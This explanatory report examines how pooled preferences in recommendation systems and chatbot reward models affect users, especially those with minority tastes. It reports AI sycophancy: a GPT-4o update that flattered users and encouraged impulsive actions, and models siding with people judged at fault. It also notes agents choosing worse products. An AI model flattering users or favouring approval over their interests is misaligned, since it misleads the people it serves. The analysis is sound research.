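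The scores often come from a reward model, a second network that learns from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score u, and the usual assumption is that

probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The reward model predicts that raters will choose an answer over one that scores a point lower about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

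A streaming service that uses collaborative filtering has data on each user and can rank shows for that person, whereas the standard reward model used to train a chatbot gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. The comparisons it learns from often come from annotators, whose tastes may differ from those of the chatbot's users. A chatbot also composes an answer instead of ranking a catalogue, so the user usually sees one suggestion and can't scroll through alternatives. However, users can tell the chatbot about their tastes, such as loving both opera and metal, and the answer can take these into account.

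### What a reward model does when raters disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income or taste. They prove that when there is hidden context, the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. With three answers, each rater in effect gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last.

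Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Borda count | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.24 |

(Only the differences between scores matter, so A's is set to 0.)

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. The fitted scores predict that 58% of raters will prefer B to A. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can reproduce all the results at once. Every rater prefers B to C, which raises B's score above A's.

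This can be a good outcome. If everyone gets a utility of 1 from their favourite, 0.5 from their second choice and 0 from their last, B averages 0.7 and A only 0.6. But if the 60% get just 0.1 from B, its average drops to 0.46 and A is the better single answer. Raters would make the same comparisons in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

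The result also depends on which answers raters compare. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Pooled comparisons favour the majority when there are only two answers, but can favour a widely acceptable compromise when there are more. The 60% could exploit this by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 0.8 and make A win.

A compromise doesn't always protect a minority with a lot at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of the customers who rate its answers come from high-income families. They prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The omission helps the majority slightly and can cost low-income students a great deal, but the comparisons don't record how much each group gains or loses, as with the ten people who chose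 between A and B earlier.

Answers that divide people can also score poorly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number for everyone. Each option from 0.8 upward had a utility of twice its number for half the people and zero for the other half, so its average utility still equalled its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which is about 0.89 for option 0.79 but only 0.50 for option 0.9, even though option 0.9 has the higher average utility.

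Pooling does not do this damage when people's disagreements are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer, because the fitted ranking then matches average utility. The proofs also assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. Real training differs from this setting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Dai and Fleisig, points out that a chatbot's possible answers are too varied to resemble a fixed list of candidates, and that the model changes while people are still rating it.

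Some evidence from real data suggests that hidden differences between raters matter. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these comparisons and tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of the prompts. Training on both sets together raised this to 25%. But these raters chose differently because they had different instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens to people with minority tastes.

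### Why raters favour familiar answers

A reward model can push a chatbot toward typical answers even when all raters have the same tastes. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes that people tend to prefer familiar, easy-to-read text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It tests this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It selects 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measures how typical each answer is by the probability a base model assigns to its wording.

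Raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. An answer's chance of being judged more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model, as its typicality relative to the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In a second check, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

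Neither result proves that the preference for typical text is a mistake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The second check didn't match the answers for correctness, so the base models may have given higher probabilities to answers that were better. In one of the four datasets, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

The mathematics shows how a modest bias could have a large effect. Suppose the reward is an answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training usually also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the base model. The best solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to

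(probability under the base model)^γ × e^(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model would tell three equally useful jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0, then γ is 1 and these proportions stay the same. If α is four times β, then γ is 5 and the proportions become 92%, 7% and 1%. The most typical joke is no funnier than the others, but the model tells it far more often because it is more typical.

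These values of α and β are invented. The measured bias can't be used directly in the formula because the paper estimated it from the average probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The derivation therefore shows how answers could narrow, but not by how much.

For someone who likes all three jokes equally, the narrowing only reduces variety. Pooling people's preferences makes it more serious, because a given person may not equally like answers that have the same average rating. A user who would have loved the third joke now hears it one time in a hundred instead of one in five.

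### How similar chatbots' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this narrowing across more than 70 language models. They took 100 questions with no single right answer from real conversations and had each model answer each question 50 times. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between answers by the cosine of their lists. In 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, with time as a river in one and a weaver in the other.

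Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that. They examined pairs of answers that took different ideas to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was still about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-question pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

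Schaeffer and colleagues also did not reproduce the two groups of metaphors. They labelled 2,150 metaphors from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. The metaphors were therefore even less varied than two groups would imply, though time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. Neither study had a human benchmark. Schaeffer's team collected some human answers to three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People have called time a river since ancient times, and might do it nearly as often as the models.

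Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models directly, using 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. The models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about an answer. The same happened when answers were similar in quality, but some of that drop is automatic, because any measure of agreement on rankings falls when there is little difference to rank. The results fit the theory that reward models handle divided opinion badly, but they do not show which users are worse off as a result.

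Nor does similarity between chatbots show that pooled preferences caused it. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared training data as one possibility. Later work points to several causes:

- *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu in which variety survived training on ideal responses and fell during preference training.
- The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. No rater had to prefer lighthouses for that to happen.
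- *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage at which variety shrinks differs between families of models, and that some models' answers are more varied than they should be.
- *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when models should have picked every option equally often, over 94% of calls produced the same one. It traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

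### When users reward flattery

Chatbots can also learn from their own users' approval, which can make them too agreeable, a problem that has little to do with minority preferences. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

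OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report testing each change separately after the release.

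The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results.

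OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. If most users enjoy praise in the moment, a separate reward model for each user would learn to flatter them too. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect. In the earlier statement, OpenAI also acknowledged a problem that does come from having one model for everyone, which is that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million weekly users.

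Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how flattering advice affects people's decisions. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

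Two experiments with 1,604 participants followed. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it, and saw either a flattering response or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to flatter and another not to. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

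| Flattering compared with non-flattering advice | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to make amends.

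It is harder to say how many of these people made a worse decision. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. Nobody independent judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Each experiment also compared flattering advice with non-flattering advice, so the differences could come partly from the non-flattering advice making people doubt themselves. The results are still the clearest evidence here that people can approve of advice that isn't good, since the same participants supplied both measures.

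### Agents that choose products

An AI agent can carry out its recommendations as well as make them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes shopping agents that select a product for the customer, who then approves the purchase. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, for example, can fill a cart and make routine purchases. If millions of customers let a few models choose for them, any product those models all tend to pick could take a large part of a market.

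Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this in a mock online shop. The shop displayed eight real products from one category at a time, in two rows of four, and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models. The researchers shuffled the products' positions between trials.

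Some choices were concentrated. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch in 45% of trials, compared with about 25% for the other two models and the 12.5% that equal shares would have given each watch. Some stapler brands never sold.

The instructions explain part of this, because they included no information about the customer and asked for a product that would work well "for a typical person". An agent that follows them will aim for the typical option, whatever its training. Allouah and colleagues also did not compare the agents' choices with human shoppers', and people too concentrate on a few popular products. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents' choices are more uniform than people's, but describes the consequences for consumer markets as underexplored.

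Pooled preferences also can't account for the large effects of page layout. Allouah and colleagues randomised positions and badges to measure their effects separately from the products' own appeal. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, up from 4.5%. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When the shop sent the products as a plain text list, items near the top still had an advantage.

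A software update could also shift demand while customers' tastes stayed the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products, and it began to favour the top row instead of the bottom row.

The badge matters for feedback loops because it passes on the shop's own recommendation. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) similarly found that agents with no instructions about the user's values relied on star ratings, bestseller badges and low prices. If a shop awards badges for sales and agents buy products that have them, those purchases will help the products keep their badges. This can happen even if the agents haven't learned from raters to favour popular products, because the badge already shows them which products are popular.

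Agents also sometimes chose dominated options, which are the clearest examples of worse decisions. Allouah and colleagues showed them products that were identical except that one had a slightly lower price or a rating 0.1 stars higher. When prices differed, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest product in about 9% of trials. When ratings differed, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated product in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Errors were rarer when the differences were larger, and newer models generally made fewer of them. With a 1% discount, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest product more than 63% of the time. However, a 1% overpayment costs the customer little, and all of these errors can occur without a conflict between majority and minority tastes.

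In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found a more serious error when they tested 12 agent models in three domains. Among items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position, each model favoured those from some websites or services over others, and the favoured sources were largely the same across models. When an item from a favoured source met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavoured source, the agents still chose it about two thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when it came from the disfavoured source.

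Hiding the source weakened this preference, and relabelling an item with a favoured source made agents choose it more often, so the source's name itself affected the choice. Song and colleagues held position constant, so layout can't explain the result. However, the models could have learned these associations from ordinary text, before any training on human preferences.

Agreement between models matters most when supply is limited. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 shippers used language models to choose among 20 carriers. Models from three developers favoured the same carrier on the first day. In a real market, that could fill one carrier's trucks and leave its competitors' empty. But reliability had no effect on deliveries in this simulation, so the results can't show whether shippers got worse service.

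Customers can steer an agent by telling it what they care about. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that agents choosing between sellers on Amazon readily adjusted to instructions about which factors to prioritise. Allouah and colleagues made their agents much more sensitive to price by asking them to prioritise it, which also weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. A minority user who states an unusual requirement may therefore do much better than one who asks for "a good stapler", but the agent still may not choose the item that meets it.

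## Whether real recommendation systems leave users better or worse off

Most of the losses described so far come from theory, simulations, or experiments in which researchers supplied the bad option themselves. But in field experiments on working services, people on average seem to do slightly better with recommendations than without them, and better with a personalised list than with a list of bestsellers. These experiments provide much less evidence about users with unusual tastes.

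Whether recommendations appear to leave users better off also depends on what researchers compare them with. Suppose Cleo would get a utility of 4 from a show she found by herself, 5 from the top show on a popularity list, 6 from a show on the service's personalised list and 8 from the best show in the catalogue. Researchers could truthfully report that the personalised list leaves her 2 better off than no recommendations, 1 better off than the popularity list or 2 worse off than a perfect system.

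### Compared with no recommendations

The experiment by Wan and colleagues took place on the website of an American retailer that sells clothing and other goods. The analysis covers 430,349 visitors over nine weeks in 2015. When visitors opened a product's page, a randomly chosen half also saw four recommended products, while the rest saw the same page without the recommendations.

The system used a version of the similar-items method. It scored each pair of products by how often visitors had viewed or bought both, giving the most weight to views of both, and recommended the four highest-scoring products of the same type. The retailer did not adjust the list to favour profitable products, so the results reflect collaborative filtering alone.

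| | No recommendations | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that ended in a purchase | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Product pages viewed per search | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| Category pages viewed per search | 1.99 | 1.90 |

A search here means one visitor's browsing within one type of product, such as women's skirts. The difference in purchases is only just statistically significant. Buyers who had recommendations also chose products that were about $0.40 cheaper, compared with an average price of about $39 for the products people looked at. The saving was larger for types of product whose prices varied more, where there is more to gain from looking around.

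Wan and colleagues also conclude that recommendations led people to products that had higher net value (value minus price) and fit their taste better. This evidence is partly circular, because they based both measures on the system's own score for each product when paired with the first product the visitor had looked at. Even a visitor who clicked on recommendations at random would tend to end up with higher-scoring products.

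High-scoring products do appeal to people, since visitors who saw no recommendations were also more likely to view and buy them. But the score is based on what other people did after looking at the same product, so a high-scoring product could still be a poor fit for a user whose tastes differ from the majority's.

Purchases and prices don't have this problem, and together they point to a small average benefit. But a lower price may mean that a shopper bought a plainer skirt rather than the same one for less.

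### Compared with a bestseller list

A bestseller list is the simplest pooled count, so replacing it with personalised rankings directly tests whether people gain from getting something other than the majority's choice. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that made this change at a large online retailer. Customers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more than customers who all saw the same bestseller ranking.

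Donnelly and colleagues then estimated consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer was willing to pay minus the price they paid. Someone who would have paid $50 for a lamp and gets it for $35 has a surplus of $15. They inferred from the rankings that the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially.

This is the best field evidence that a personalised system can serve customers better than following the majority's choices, even when it also serves the company's interests. Consumer surplus is closer to utility than clicks are, but it depends on the most a person would have paid, which nobody observes. Donnelly and colleagues had to infer it from a model of how people search and choose. Adding up surplus in dollars also gives more weight to customers with more money to spend.

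### Why two experiments on diversity disagree

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) describes a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with 82,290 products and more than 1.1 million users. Compared with no recommendations, collaborative filtering made total sales less diverse across a wide range of product categories. The effect was larger when the system learned from joint purchases than from joint views.

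Niche products still sold more than they would have without recommendations, but their share fell because popular products gained even more. For example, if an obscure lamp goes from 10 sales to 12 while a popular one goes from 100 to 150, the obscure lamp's share drops from 9.1% to 7.4%. Sales are more concentrated, yet two more people have found a lamp they might never have seen. Individual customers' purchases also did not always become less diverse, a possibility Fleder and Hosanagar had raised with their simulation.

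Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the opposite pattern at Spotify. They recommended podcasts to about 900,000 users in 17 countries. Some users got podcasts chosen based on their music listening history, while the others got podcasts popular among people of similar age and background.

| Effect of personalised podcast recommendations | Change |
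|---|---|
| Podcast streams | +28.90% |
| Diversity of one person's podcast streams | −11.51% |
| Diversity of all users' streams together | +5.96% |

Each person listened to a narrower range of content, but users became less alike in what they listened to, which is the opposite of homogenization.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compared recommendations with. Lee and Hosanagar compared them with no recommendations, whereas Holtz and colleagues compared them with popularity lists, which had already been sending many people to the same podcasts. The results of Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation also depended on the comparison. But podcasts differ from household goods, and the two systems used different data, which may also explain some of the disagreement.

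Neither result shows whether anyone chose badly, because less diverse choices can still be better. The 28.90% rise in streams is encouraging, but it measures engagement, which has all the problems illustrated by the potato chip example.

Holtz and colleagues also observed changes in what people streamed from parts of the app outside the experiment. Recommendations can therefore influence choices that users seem to make on their own initiative, and the feedback loop can extend beyond the recommended list.

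### When the seller's profit decides the order

A company may know what its customers would like and still show them something else first. Suppose it lists two films, and whichever is first sells 100 times while the other sells 50 times. Each sale of film A earns the company $1.00 and gives the viewer a surplus of $2.00. Each sale of film B earns $1.20 and gives the viewer $1.50. Listing B first instead of A raises the company's earnings from $160 to $170 but lowers the viewers' total surplus from $275 to $250.

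| | Company's profit | Viewers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | $160 | $275 | $435 |
| B first | $170 | $250 | $420 |

The company gains $10 by putting B first, and its viewers lose $25. They would lose the same amount if they all had the same tastes, so favouring the majority's choice doesn't cause this loss.

In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (2021), Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues estimated the size of such losses on a telecommunications company's video-on-demand service. Over half a year, the company gave more than 600,000 households a new menu of films. It randomised which films each household saw, their order, and whether they were offered at the usual price or at a discount averaging 25%.

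Households responded less to price when a film appeared in one of the first two places on the menu. Among customers with the more expensive subscription, a 1% higher price cut sales by about 0.23% in those places and 0.30% further along. For the cheaper subscription, the figures were about 0.69% and 0.76%. A company can exploit this when deciding where to put each film.

Zhang and colleagues used estimates from the experiment to simulate different recommendation systems, which the experiment had not tested on customers. The simulations used 1,000 random sets of 15 films. The table gives average losses compared with the best achievable result in each column.

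| What the order of films maximises | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | −8.44% | best | −2.07% |
| Consumer surplus | best | −7.17% | −1.62% |

Total welfare is consumer surplus plus profit. In the worst set of films, maximising profit cost consumers 28.7% of their surplus.

The profit-maximising order gave customers, on average, at least as much surplus as four systems that companies commonly use: an order based on the customer's preferred genre, and lists of the most-sold, most-rated or highest-rated films. Those simple lists aren't designed to exploit customers, but they don't serve them especially well either. A different order would have been better for customers than the profit-maximising one.

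The percentages are less certain than they look. The menu produced only 2,238 sales, and the difference in attention to price came mainly from the menu's first four months. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model also assumes that a 1% price rise cuts sales by more than 1%, but the measured responses were much weaker. The researchers report that these weak responses do not explain why the profit-maximising order compares well with the common lists.

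The calculation also assumes that people's willingness to pay for a film reflects how much they enjoy it. If people pay more for the first film only because it is first, they may not get more enjoyment from it, in which case their true surplus would be lower than the estimate.

### Why a firm may recommend a poor match

*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that a firm can profit from recommending a product to people for whom it is worth less than it costs to supply. The model has two kinds of customer. Flexible customers all value the product equally, while picky customers value it highly if it matches their taste and very little if it doesn't. The firm knows whether the product matches a picky customer's taste, but the customer can't tell before buying.

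Suppose a product costs 50 to supply and the firm has 100 customers:

- 70 flexible customers value it at 80.
- 15 picky customers would find it a good match and value it at 100.
- 15 picky customers would find it a bad match and value it at 20.

The firm could set a price of 80 and recommend the product to picky customers only when it suits them. It would then sell 85 units at a profit of 30 each, or 2,550 in total. Each of the 15 well-matched customers would pay 80 for something worth 100.

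The firm can turn that surplus of 20 into extra sales by also recommending the product to five of the badly matched customers. A picky customer who gets a recommendation now has a 15 in 20 chance of a good match. The product's expected value to them is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, which is just enough to justify the price. The firm sells 90 units and makes 2,700. The five badly matched customers lose 60 each, or 300 in total, which cancels out what the other 15 gain.

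Alternatively, the firm could recommend accurately and charge picky customers 100. To keep the flexible customers, it would have to sell to them at a lower price elsewhere, perhaps on a separate website with no recommendations. If the inconvenience of that website lowers the product's value by 10, the firm can charge 70 there. Its total profit is then 15 × 50 + 70 × 20 = 2,150, which is less than it would earn by inflating its recommendations.

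As the share of picky customers grows, the higher price becomes more attractive. With these numbers, the firm inflates its recommendations when fewer than two thirds of its customers are picky. In general, the threshold is

d / (d + ½ × (c − l) × (h − m) / (m − l))

where c is the cost, h and l are the values of a good and a bad match, m is the flexible customers' value, and d is the inconvenience of the other website. (If m − c is smaller than d, it takes the place of d.) A small group of customers who care a lot about fit is therefore exposed to bad recommendations even from a firm that understands every one of them perfectly.

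Banning inflated recommendations may help or make things worse. With 30 picky customers, the firm would keep the price at 80 and recommend accurately, which would eliminate the five wasteful sales. With 60, the firm would switch to the two-website scheme. The 40 flexible customers would then suffer a total inconvenience of 400, more than the 300 lost to ten wasteful sales before the ban.

In the model, customers know how often the firm inflates its recommendations and discount them accordingly, so picky customers do no worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Real customers may be more trusting. In the charger experiments, nearly half of the participants followed advice to choose a visibly worse product.

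### Motives, majorities and prices

In *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, a report for Norway's competition authority, Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025) distinguish strategic bias, which serves the platform's own interests, from systemic bias, which comes from incomplete or uneven data. Popularity bias is systemic. One test for telling the two apart is whether the harm would remain if the company wanted only to please its users. The harm in the theorem on group-blind systems would remain, because the system lacks information about the person it is serving, but the harm in Peitz and Sobolev's model would not.

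One ranking can contain both kinds of bias, and outsiders see only the result. Even for a bias as simple as a shop promoting its own goods, the findings depend on how researchers measure it. Garcia Pires and colleagues describe two studies of Amazon. Waldfogel examined more than 8 million search results and found that Amazon's own products ranked an average of 24 positions higher than similar products from other sellers. Jürgensmeier and Skiera measured products' visibility across the whole site and found little evidence that Amazon systematically favoured itself.

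A company's motives can also add to the bias towards popular items. In the video-on-demand experiment, customers were less sensitive to the price of films in the top positions only when those films were well known. A company that cared only about profit would therefore have a reason to put popular films first, even if it had learned nothing from the majority's choices. This makes a list of mostly popular films weak evidence of whether the profit motive or learning from the majority produced it.

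Sellers' prices can also harm users in a way that involves neither bias. Kaye used data on hotel bookings from an online travel platform and a model of demand to estimate the effect of personalised recommendations.

| | Change in consumer surplus, as a share of booking revenue |
|---|---|
| Hotels keep their prices | +2.3% (about $0.9 billion) |
| Hotels adjust their prices | −5% (about $2 billion) |

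Personalised recommendations help travellers find less well-known hotels that suit them, but they also let hotels charge more. A hotel shown mainly to people who already like what it offers has less need to compete on price, so travellers can end up worse off even when they find a hotel that suits them better.

These are estimates from a model, and hotels may not react exactly as it predicts. If the estimates are roughly right, experiments that give recommendations to only some customers could overstate the benefit. Sellers normally set one price for everyone, so a price rise caused by recommendations would affect customers who received them and customers who didn't, and comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

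Recommendation systems may be especially likely to harm users with niche tastes. In a model by Garcia Pires and colleagues, recommending similar products lowers prices in established mass markets but raises them in young niche markets, where consumers end up worse off.

### Choosing well with the system and worse without it

People may also come to depend on a system that serves them well. Rafieian and Zuo analyse this in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning* for products that people can judge fully only after trying them. A viewer can see a film's genre beforehand, but not whether the ending will surprise them. Viewers may also be unsure of their own tastes, such as how much they like a director's style, and they learn these tastes by watching.

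Rafieian and Zuo compare two kinds of user. A self-exploring user guesses their own tastes, picks the film that seems best on that guess, and revises the guess after watching. A dependent user always watches what the system recommends, and also learns from the experience. The system's only objective is to satisfy its users, so a conflict of interest can't explain any difference in how well the two users do.

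Even a self-exploring user who knows their own tastes perfectly will sometimes choose badly, because part of what matters is hidden until after the film. The system can estimate the hidden part from the ratings of people who have already watched it. Rafieian and Zuo prove that, over T choices, the dependent user's total advantage is at least

g × T − √(2σ² × r × H × T)

where g is the average loss from judging films by their visible features alone, σ² is the random variation in how much a person enjoys a film, and r is the number of numbers in each of the system's lists. H measures how unsure the system is at the start about which film is best for this user. If it considers N films equally likely, H is the natural logarithm of N.

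The first term grows faster than the second, so the system eventually has an advantage whenever g is above zero. With 1,000 films and Rafieian and Zuo's values for film recommendations, σ = 0.5 and r = 40, the formula guarantees an advantage only after about 550 films if g is half a star. The real advantage can appear much sooner, because the formula gives only a minimum.

Rafieian and Zuo used the MovieLens ratings of 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films. They set aside 20 of each person's films and checked which of these the system would recommend and which the person would pick without it. They could score either choice by the rating the person had given that film. This is an advantage over most simulations, where the researchers invent the utilities.

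A matrix factorization model chose better films than a list based on average ratings did. It also soon did better than a simulated user who knew their own tastes from the start. But that user judged films only by their average rating and 50 descriptive tags, whereas a real person might also know that they can't stand a certain actor.

The benefit varied with how unusual a person's taste was. Rafieian and Zuo sorted users into five groups by how closely their ratings followed the average. People with moderately unusual tastes gained the most from the system compared with choosing for themselves. The most mainstream users gained less because average ratings already predicted their tastes well, and the most unusual users gained less because other people's ratings were little help in predicting theirs. This supports a milder version of the usual concern about minority users, since those with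 the most unusual tastes still gained from the system.

The cost to dependent users appears when they have to choose without the system. Rafieian and Zuo measure this by counterfactual regret. Regret here is the shortfall from the best available option, as in the bandit models. Counterfactual regret is the same shortfall for the option the person would have chosen if the system had been unavailable just then, given what they had learned so far:

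counterfactual regret = Σ (utility of the best option − utility of the option the person would have chosen alone)

with one term for each choice. Suppose the best film on offer is worth 5 stars to two users. The dependent user follows a recommendation and gets a 4.5-star film, but would have picked a 3.5-star film alone. The self-exploring user picks a 3.8-star film.

| Invented example | Regret | Counterfactual regret |
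|---|---|---|
| Dependent user | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Self-exploring user | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the MovieLens results, dependent users chose better than self-exploring users while they had the system, and worse without it. Dependent users' beliefs about their own tastes had also changed less, probably because the system soon settled on a narrow range of films. Someone who watches only well-chosen thrillers learns little about whether they like documentaries.

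Rafieian and Zuo then made the system unavailable at random. When it was missing for 30% of choices, users did almost as well overall as those who always had it, and their counterfactual regret fell to about the level of users who explored on their own. Making some choices without the system apparently taught them most of what they would have learned by exploring all the time.

This part of the study is a simulation, although it uses real ratings. It assumes that people without recommendations will explore thoughtfully, but many might turn to a bestseller list instead. It also assumes that people learn only by watching films. In the MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations prompted people to look up films' details, which could also teach them something.

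The lost learning matters less for someone who will always have a good system, since they may never need to choose without it. It matters more if a user changes services or the company starts putting its own profit first. A user with a poor sense of their own taste would find it harder to notice that the recommendations had become worse.

### What the field studies have not measured

No study described here has followed real users for years and measured how good each person's choices were for them. Wan and colleagues' experiment lasted nine weeks, and the video-on-demand experiment lasted half a year. Their outcomes were purchases, prices and surplus. These were mostly averaged over all customers, which can hide losses to a minority.

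Measuring how recommendations affect minority users separately takes a very large experiment. Wan and colleagues had data on 573,665 searches, and the effect on purchases was only just detectable. If minority users had made a tenth of those searches, the margin of error for them would have been about three times as wide. The experiment could then have reliably detected only a change of roughly 0.4 percentage points or more in their purchase rate, such as a fall from 6.0% to 5.6%. Researchers would also have to identify the minority users from behaviour that recommendations had not yet influenced.

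Feedback loops are even harder to test this way. The retailer's system updated its scores every day from the behaviour of visitors who saw recommendations and visitors who did not, and both groups shopped from the same catalogue. Comparing the groups therefore could not isolate any drift that the loop caused in those scores. As a result, these experiments do not directly test the losses of utility found in simulations of retraining.

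To measure these effects, a service would have to run several copies of its system in parallel, each learning only from its own users, much as Music Lab kept its worlds separate. It would also need a measure of utility that did not come from the system. For example, it could ask a random sample of users to try and rate two items, one recommended and one the system had passed over, without telling them which was which. Repeating this over several years would show whether users with unusual tastes were becoming worse off relative to others.

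## Ways to reduce the harm and what they cost

Most remedies address only one of the four steps where harm can arise: pooling, modelling, the human response and retraining. This report has already described two remedies for the modelling step: penalising the popularity layer and representing each user with several lists of numbers. Others change the data, the display, the system's goal or users' control over the system. The people who bear a remedy's drawbacks are often not the ones who benefit from it.

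### Weighting choices by what users saw

Retraining goes wrong partly because logged counts of users' choices don't account for how often the system showed each item. Suppose a service with 100 users shows item A to 90 of them, chosen at random, and 45 click. It shows item B to the other 10, and 8 click. A leads by 45 clicks to 8, even though 80% of the users shown B clicked on it, compared with 50% of those shown A.

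Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each click by the probability that the user would see the item, which statisticians call the propensity:

estimated click rate = Σ (1 / probability of seeing the item) / number of users

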